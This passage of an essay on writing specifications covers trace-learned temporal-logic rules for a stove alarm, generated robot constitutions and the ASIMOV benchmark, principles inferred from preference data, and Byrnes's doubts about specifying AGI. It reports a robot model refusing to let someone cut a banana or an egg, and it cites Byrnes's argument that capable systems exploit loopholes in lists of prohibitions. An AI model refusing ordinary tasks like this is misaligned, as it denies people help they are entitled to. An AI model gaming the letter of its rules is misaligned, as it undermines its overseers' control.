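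Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas. When the program compared every remaining candidate, it identified all 36, with fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial traces. Another program, which had been given the target formula, answered the questions in place of a user, so the results don't show how well people would answer them.

### Long recordings, wrong labels and missing words

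The solver's task grows quickly with the length of the recordings. In Neider and Gavran's translation, part of the task grows with the cube of the trace length, so a trace ten times as long can make that part a thousand times as large. In their tests, the solver frequently ran out of time once the traces contained more than about 2,000 moments in total, or 200 traces of ten moments each. A kitchen camera that takes ten pictures a second would exceed 2,000 moments in less than four minutes.

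A second method by Neider and Gavran learns formulas from small groups of traces and combines them in a decision tree. With the best settings it finished all 192 tests, but its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large. In *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025) explain that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A complete search can't go much beyond size 8. Their program therefore searches completely up to a limited size, then uses "and" and "or" to combine the formulas it has found. It was more than 100 times faster than earlier programs on over 70 per cent of the test problems.

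Wrong labels are a separate problem, because the formula has to fit every trace. Suppose somebody labels the readings 50, 62, 66 "stay silent". In terms of h, this trace is identical to the first one in the table, which is labeled "react", so no formula fits both. *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) describes a version of the task in which a formula may misclassify some traces. This helps if the label was a mistake, but the permitted errors can include every fire, as with a PAC guarantee.

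The label might also be right. Perhaps the labeller considers 66°C too cool to matter, and the contradiction arises because h treats 66°C and 70°C alike. Somebody chose the 60°C threshold before the program saw any traces. Bathie and colleagues note that researchers who work with physical systems prefer signal temporal logic, which includes numerical limits, and that programs can fit those limits to data. People still have to decide which quantities to record, because a program that has only temperatures can't produce a rule about whether anyone is in the room.

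If the alarm had a camera instead of a thermometer, it would need a learned component to determine whether h is true. If that component checked once a second and wrongly reported a hot pan in 1 per cent of checks, it would make 36 false reports an hour. If the errors were independent, F(h ∧ X h) would reduce these to about one false alarm every three hours, because two errors in a row would have a probability of 1 in 10,000. But SMIRK's errors came in runs, and a kitchen camera's probably would too, so the alarm would still go off for cold pans even though the formula is exact and readable.

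Neider regards learning a formula from scratch as only a first step. He would prefer engineers to write a sketch of the specification and let a program fill in the missing parts.

### Robot rules from altered photographs

Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, can apply rules that contain ordinary words such as "harm" and "unattended". *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses such models to write sets of rules for robots, called constitutions, and then to apply them. The paper's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model's judgments of instructions match people's.

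The researchers at Google DeepMind generated rules as follows:

1. They took an ordinary photograph of a home or office from a robot's camera or one that a person wore.
2. A model that processes images and text proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator made it.
3. The first model invented situations for the new picture, with desirable and undesirable instructions, and wrote rules against the undesirable ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
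4. A program went through the rules and added each to the constitution only if it was not already covered and didn't conflict with the others.

The researchers then had a language model amend many of the constitutions. The model invented a case in which following a rule would be wrong, then changed the rule to allow for it. For Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being, the case was life-saving surgery, and the amended law refers to minimising harm. The process can repeat until the model finds no more cases, though the researchers usually stopped after a set number of rounds.

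Sermanet and colleagues measured the agreement between the model's judgements and 1,140 labels from people. They also ran a version in which they told the model to reverse its sense of good and bad but obey the constitution strictly. Agreement in this version should depend mainly on the constitution's text.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal agreement | Agreement with reversed values |
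|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The researchers' best reported result, 84.3 per cent, is the average of the two figures in the last row. In normal use, the constitution in that row improved agreement by only about four points over no constitution, and the 32 generated rules reduced agreement. The comparison with no constitution is also uneven. That model had no rules to check against, so the researchers had to ask it a vaguer question, whether an instruction was undesirable. They also compared 339 constitutions, so the best scores are probably partly due to chance.

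The last column shows more clearly what the text contributes. "Good Person" relies on the model's own idea of goodness, and agreement fell by more than 27 points when the researchers reversed that idea. Agreement fell by less than seven points with the longest constitution. But few people would read its 300,000 characters closely enough to correct them, and a text that long also slows the robot down.

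Even a sensible rule needs interpretation. In one test, the model correctly rejected an instruction to leave a kitchen with the stove still on, based on a rule about addressing hazards, particularly those involving fire or electricity. The rule doesn't mention stoves or empty rooms, so the model had to infer that it applied. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because it considered the banana a fragile item. It also objected to cutting an egg, citing a rule against harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues consider the banana refusal a failure of common sense, but not the egg objection, because people disagree about the ethics of eating animals.

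*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents the benchmark's successor, which adds tests of whether a model complies with stated physical constraints. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *EmbodiSafety* that tests centred on rule following and yes-or-no judgements don't adequately assess whether a model understands hazards. Their own benchmark has 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about a longer course of action.

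### Principles inferred from people's choices

Chatbot developers often collect examples by showing people two answers and asking which is better. These choices don't include reasons, so Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) try to recover them in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. A language model looks at each pair and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how often each would have led to the recorded choice. The most successful principles form a constitution, which a language model then uses to predict choices it hasn't seen.

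A model might predict people's choices well because its default preferences match theirs. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the choices in a set of human judgements, so that those preferences would lead to wrong predictions. A standard model without the principles agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed choices, while GPT-4o agreed with 66 per cent when given principles inferred from only 65 pairs. The principles had therefore captured part of what the examples contained. But GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so the result also depended on the model.

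Clifford, Amir and colleagues measured this dependence in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026). They point out that a list of principles isn't a decision rule, because it doesn't specify how to combine them. The makers of the stove alarm might write "react to unattended heat" and "stay silent during ordinary cooking". Both principles apply to a pot of stock that simmers for hours in an empty kitchen, and the list doesn't specify which takes priority.

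The researchers compared two ways of applying the same principles. In the first, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the second, the model applied each principle separately, and the answer with more votes won. The two methods agreed on 73.4 per cent of the pairs, whereas random choices would agree on half. The first method matched people's choices in 64.5 per cent of cases and the second in 60.7 per cent.

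Models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured in 73.0 per cent of cases. Agreement within a single model was 80.5 per cent, so variation between models explains only part of the disagreement.

Clifford and colleagues then rewrote principles more clearly, using cases in which those principles had failed. Agreement between the two ways of applying the list rose to 78.4 per cent, and their accuracy became nearly equal, at 65.5 and 64.6 per cent. More than a fifth of the decisions still depended on which way was used. The figures are averages over six sets of models, including some small ones, so a stronger model might be more consistent. A program produced the principles, whereas people writing rules with these disagreements in mind could state priorities and give worked cases.

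### Specifying a system whose job nobody can list

In 2022 Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that for general-purpose AI "we just have to sit down and actually write a damn specification". He imagined hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and error tolerances for each area of use. He had earlier criticised people worried about AI catastrophes for rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields.

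Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who had worked at an engineering firm, replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that his colleagues there could specify a sensor because they knew its job, which was to output a certain measurement every so many milliseconds, with limited noise and drift, within stated surroundings. He contrasts this with an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that founds and runs a company by itself. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have listed the right decisions for a cloud-computing business, because that kind of business didn't exist. An AGI like this would be valuable because it would do things nobody had thought of. Byrnes concludes that its specification would presumably have to concern its motives or disposition, and he doesn't know how to write or test such a specification.

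He thinks anything that has to work the first time in a new situation requires, at the very least, a deep understanding of the system, checked against many kinds of measurement. He doesn't reject engineering practice, but he objects that nobody yet knows how to achieve this understanding for an AGI.

Byrnes objects to specifying only what the system must not do, such as break the law. He argues that a capable system that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the system follows the spirit, he sees no advantage in a 300-page list over the single rule "Don't do bad things".

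The ASIMOV results count against the second half of this answer, at least for current models. When the model's own values were unreliable, the long constitution preserved far more agreement than the short one about being a good person. Detailed rules can therefore limit how much depends on the reader's idea of "bad". The results don't address loopholes, because the researchers told the model to obey its rules strictly, and it had no goal of its own that evading them would serve.

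One commenter on Byrnes's essay wrote that a large part of safety work on current assistants such as ChatGPT consists of writing a giant specification. It covers how the model should respond to requests for a bioweapon, requests for medical advice and questions about whether it is conscious, and it grows as models become more capable. The commenter broadly agreed with Byrnes about AGI, but thought that this experience made his argument seem counterintuitive to people who trust current trends. The practice shows that developers find long behavioural documents useful, but not how far those documents determine an assistant's behaviour. Clifford and colleagues' results suggest that models may apply the same clauses differently.

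Another commenter recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, who studies industrial accidents. Engineers who use these methods specify the unwanted outcome and the states in which events outside the system's control could cause it. If lightning must not strike a device, for example, its designers can treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a state to prevent. The makers of the stove alarm could similarly forbid the state described in their labelling instruction, a ring left on in an empty room, which sensors can detect. They wouldn't need to define dangerous heat, but the rule wouldn't cover a pan that catches fire while the cook is watching it.

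A third commenter suggested making single model responses highly reliable on narrow tasks, for example 99.99 per cent successful against certain kinds of hacks. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track. A car that is 99.99 per cent reliable there may still fail in cold rain, so the track result applies elsewhere only if engineers understand the car well enough to predict how different conditions will affect it.

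The stove alarm and the emergency brake are more like Byrnes's sensor than his company founder, because each has a limited job. Achiam's pages of behaviours and tolerances could therefore cover much of what people want from such a component. Kuwajima and colleagues already do this for pedestrians with test conditions and recognition rates.

### What the words depend on

A written rule reduces the need for examples most when people can measits terms. Once the makers accept "two consecutive readings of 60°C or above", the rule determines the answer for every sequence of readings. They need more examples only to find out whether the rule suits real kitchens.

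Rules that use terms such as "fragile", "harm" or "ordinary cooking" still depend on examples for the meaning of those terms. People learn such terms largely from instances, and language models learn them from text that other people wrote. To find out whether a model uses "fragile" as cooks do, its makers have to collect labelled cases again.

Kripke's argument also applies to measured terms. But people with thermometers rarely disagree about whether something is at 60 degrees, while Clifford and colleagues' models often disagreed about which answer a principle favoured.

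Stating requirements in words still has advantages. Somebody who reads the rule against harming living things can add that eggs for cooking don't count. That sentence covers every such egg, whereas a few labelled pictures of eggs might instead teach a network something about their shape or colour. A model may misapply the new sentence too, but people can then point to what it violated.

For burning sugar, the makers could write that a covered pan counts as dangerous as long as smoke escapes from under the lid. That rule would settle the disagreement between the two cooks and give labellers a reason they could apply to the next covered pan. The camera's developers would still need labelled pictures to train it to distinguish smoke from steam.
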